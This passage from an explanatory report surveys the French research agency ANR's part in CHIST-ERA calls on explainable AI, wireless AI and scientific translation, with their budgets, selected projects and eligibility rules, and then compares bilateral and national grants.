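| Past, present and next step | 100% | 100% |
| Past, present and all later steps | 100% | 100% |

Only the programs that used both past and future were perfect under both kinds of noise. Their advantage was smaller for the causal diagram, because the program that used the present and all later steps also got every arrow right. The full method also succeeded with five quantities. The researchers expect that a chain of several hidden quantities may need more information about the future, and they have not yet extended the method to continuous quantities.

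This work is mostly groundwork for explanations. With a correct diagram, someone could work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, but the researchers did not generate such answers or show the diagrams to people. A world of three numbers is also much simpler than most settings where people would need an agent's actions explained.

*CausalXRL* (2026) is unrelated to the CHIST-ERA project of the same name. This framework explains agents' behaviour with causal graphs, and its developers tested it on four benchmarks and collected feedback from participants.

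## Which other transnational AI calls has the ANR joined?

CHIST-ERA supported AI research before its 2019 call on explainable machine learning. A 2016 topic was lifelong learning, in which a system keeps acquiring skills after its initial training. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists a 2017 topic on robots that recognise and handle objects. A 2018 topic was analogue computing for AI, which replaces some digital arithmetic with physical quantities such as voltages. After 2019, the funders chose two more topics centred on AI, one on wireless networks in 2022 and one on the translation of science in 2025. In the other calls, AI was at most a tool for research on something else.

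### Brains, social networks and radio

For Call 2020, the funders chose brain-computer interfaces and sustainable computing. They accepted ten projects, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's announcement *CHIST-ERA 2021* (2021). Brain-computer interfaces usually rely on machine learning to turn brain signals into commands, but machine learning was not itself the topic.

The funders also dropped the short proposal, according to ERA-LEARN's *CHIST-ERA Call 2020*, and later calls kept the single stage. In 2019, about half of the consortia were rejected after writing only a short proposal. From Call 2020 on, every consortium had to write a full one, but selection was faster because one panel round replaced two.

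One topic of Call 2021 was how to detect and limit misbehaviour on social networks, and the other was tiny devices that combine electronics, light and mechanical movement. ANR's *12th Call of the CHIST-ERA ERA-NET* gives a budget of €10.2 million from 18 countries.

The ANR supported a project called HAMISON on the social network topic. Its applicants proposed to study organised disinformation as a whole, including who starts a campaign, which accounts and media carry it, and what the organisers intend, according to ANR's *Holistic Analysis of Organised Misinformation Activity in Social Networks*. CIMPLE, from the 2019 call, had focused on explaining to readers why a post was misleading. *Holistic Analysis of Organised Misinformation Activity in Social Networks (HAMiSoN)*, a page by ZHAW, one of the Swiss partners, gives a project budget of €1,105,619 and lists the French company Synapse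 Développement as a partner.

Call 2022 again included AI as a separate topic, under the name "wireless AI". Phones, sensors and vehicles share a limited range of radio frequencies, so a network must constantly determine which device may transmit, on which frequency and with how much power. CHIST-ERA (2022) sought machine-learning methods that would improve these decisions as traffic grows, with shorter delays and lower energy use. Projects had to combine software with hardware prototypes. The funders asked for trustworthy AI only in processing close to the user's device and did not ask for explanations of the network's decisions.

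The call's other topic was the security and privacy of distributed systems, which have no central computer. It could also include AI research, since one suggested outcome was easier federated learning, a way of training a shared model without moving users' data.

The ANR set aside €2.5 million for the two topics, more than twice as much as any other funder, and expected to support 7 to 10 projects. ANR's *CHIST-ERA Call 2022* (2023) names ten projects with French partners. Judging by their titles and summaries, four are on wireless AI: CHASER, MLDR, MUSE-COM^2 and PASSIONATE. ANR's *MLDR*, for example, argues that services such as holographic calls and fully automated factories are making the radio link between devices and the network extremely complex.

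The other six are on security. At least one of them, GRAPHS4SEC, uses graph neural networks, which were also the basis of GraphNEx in the 2019 call. Researchers in France coordinate two of the six, PATTERN and REDONDA.

Two further calls had little to do with AI. One, on open research data and software, brought together 11 countries and €6 million, according to ANR's *Call Open & Re-usable Research Data & Software (ORD) of the CHIST-ERA*. The other, Call 2023, covered geographic information systems and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. ANR's *14th Call of the CHIST-ERA ERA-NET* lists 20 countries and €11.56 million for this call.

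### Call 2025: translating science

Call 2025 had one topic, "Science in your Own Language", on the machine translation of research. The funders wanted to help scientists who must publish or compete in a foreign language, as well as readers who cannot follow the original. One problem CHIST-ERA (2025) raised was whether reviewers could reliably judge a research proposal written in another language. A single mistranslated word can reverse an argument, and scientific documents also contain tables, images and cross-references that a system has to keep consistent. Projects could work on translation, access to databases in several languages, or detecting fraud and plagiarism across languages.

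In 2025 the funders were stricter about testing than in 2019, when they had asked for objective benchmarks for explanations but left much of the design open. They now expected every project to have an evaluation plan that fixed its datasets and performance indicators in advance, and the panel marked this plan. The funders also gave all four criteria equal weight, so relevance to the topic counted for a quarter of the total mark, compared with a sixth in Call 2022.

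The call text first suggested that consortia request €250,000 to €500,000. ANR's *Call CHIST-ERA 2025* (2025) includes a correction raising the range to €500,000 to €750,000. The correction is dated "03.05.2025", presumably 5 March, because the call closed on 15 April. The €7.15 million available could have funded at least 14 projects at the original size and about 10 to 14 at the corrected size.

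Consortia submitted 29 applications, and the funders selected nine, according to SNSF's *CHIST-ERA*. The figures differ slightly in a letter from the call secretariat quoted on Oxymoral, a website at a Slovak university: 28 eligible proposals, 19 above the quality cut-off, 8 selected and 2 in reserve. The funders probably moved one project up from the reserve list later. With nine projects, the success rate was 31%, almost three times the 2019 rate.

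Five of the nine projects include French partners, according to ANR's *CHIST-ERA Call 2025* (2025). The ANR published the coordinators' names but not the French teams or their grants.

| Project | Coordinator | Partner countries |
|---|---|---|
| CLASiK | Jorge Gracia | Estonia, Spain, France |
| CLingS | Valentina Fedchenko | France, Slovakia, Taiwan |
| CRITICS | Rodrigo Agerri | Switzerland, Spain, France, Lithuania |
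| MUTASK | Mikołaj Leszczuk | Switzerland, France, Poland |
| OSCAIL | Sheila Castilho | Switzerland, Ireland, Estonia, Finland, France |

CRITICS shares researchers with two earlier projects. Agerri worked on the ANTIDOTE experiments with medical exam questions, and the Swiss partners, Mark Cieliebak and Jan Deriu, worked on HAMISON. The CRITICS team plans to combine translation by large language models with teaching modules adapted to local contexts and automated tools for assessing critical thinking. The MUTASK team wants to turn scientific material into summaries and interactive videos, while OSCAIL's partners are collecting language-specific data to improve machine translation. CRITICS, MUTASK and OSCAIL are at most about a year old, so these are still plans.

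### How the ANR's terms changed

The ANR publishes its own conditions for French applicants with each call. Its maximum grant per project was the same in 2025 as in 2019, so inflation has reduced what the grant can buy. The conditions on partners and research data changed more.

In its terms for Call 2022, the ANR excluded any project with a partner in Russia or Belarus, in line with EU sanctions. A year later it narrowed the rule to the teams requesting French funding. A French laboratory that joined a consortium with a Russian or Belarusian partner would lose its own eligibility, but the ANR no longer declared the whole project ineligible. For Call 2025 it extended the exclusion to partners in parts of Ukraine that the Ukrainian government does not control.

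Under the Call 2022 terms, the ANR could send French applicants' projects with partners outside the EU to the research ministry's senior defence and security official for a further check. A negative opinion blocked selection, and the official did not have to give the applicants a reason. This could affect ordinary collaborations, since six of the ten projects selected with French teams in that call had at least one partner from Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Türkiye, all of which are outside the EU.

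French teams have to satisfy both the ANR's and CHIST-ERA's rules on openness. By Call 2023, the ANR wanted a data management plan, which sets out how a team will store and share its data, within six months of the project's start. It recommended a French online tool for writing the plan. In Call 2025, CHIST-ERA required a plan at the beginning of the project through a different tool, so a French team may have to prepare two versions of the same plan. CHIST-ERA also required each consortium to appoint an open science coordinator and made open-source licences compulsory for software, whereas the ANR recommended free licences.

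### A smaller network

The calls have shrunk since 2019, although the ANR still supplies a large part of the money.

| | Call 2019 | Call 2022 | Call 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total budget | €16 million | €12 million | €7.15 million |
| ANR budget | €2 million | €2.5 million | €1.5 million |
| ANR share of the total | 13% | 21% | 21% |
| Projects the ANR expected to support | 8 to 10 | 7 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
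| Projects selected with French partners | 9 | 10 | 5 |

Much of the drop in the 2025 budget comes from having one topic instead of two. The budget per topic was €8 million in 2019, €6 million in 2022 and €7.15 million in 2025. However, the number of participating countries fell from 22 in Call 2022 to 13 in Call 2025. This makes it harder to build a consortium, because partners in Germany, Italy or Portugal, for example, could not receive funding through the 2025 call.

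Call 2025 appears to be the network's latest, and there is no clear sign of a call for 2026. The 2025 call was in addition to the six that CORDIS lists under the current EU grant. The network could continue after the grant ends, because the EU stopped co-funding the research after the 2019 call and the national agencies have carried on without that money. It is less clear who would pay for the shared work of running the calls. The network will still have projects to monitor until at least late 2028, since the 2025 projects could start from November 2025 and last two or three years.

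### Calls with one or two other countries

The ANR also arranges calls directly with foreign agencies. In 2019 it launched an AI call with Germany and Japan, which reportedly led to nine projects. Two covered topics close to those of the explainability call: RECOMP, on checking whether AI systems comply with rules, and TOSAI, on safer AI. A French-German AI call of October 2020 was larger, with a reported 21 projects and €12 million in total.

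Assembling a consortium is simpler for these calls than for CHIST-ERA's. A French team needs a partner in one or two named countries, whereas a CHIST-ERA consortium needs partners from at least three countries and often has four or five. Fewer agencies take part, so there are also fewer budgets that can run out and fewer sets of national rules. But the choice of partners is narrow. A French group that needs Spanish clinical data or a Polish language specialist cannot bring a partner from Spain or Poland into a French-German call on the same terms.

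In 2022 the ANR and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) ran a bilateral call on two topics, "Trusted Quality AI Systems" and the exploration of unknown materials. The results list from the ANR (2022) shows no selected project under either topic and gives no reason. The proposals may have been too weak, or the two agencies may not have agreed on which to fund.

### National grants for explainability

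The ANR also funds explainability research through purely national grants, such as €195,207 for the FAbLe project and €528,120 for Pierre Marquis's AI chair. The seven known French grants for explainable AI in Call 2019 average about €256,000, which is somewhat more than FAbLe received and about half of what the chair received. This suggests that a French team in a CHIST-ERA consortium gets about as much as a modest national project, but two examples are too few to show which route the ANR favours. The grants also cover different things, because a chair supports one researcher's programme, while a CHIST-ERA grant pays for the French part of a joint project such as ANTIDOTE, which was worth about €970,000 in total.
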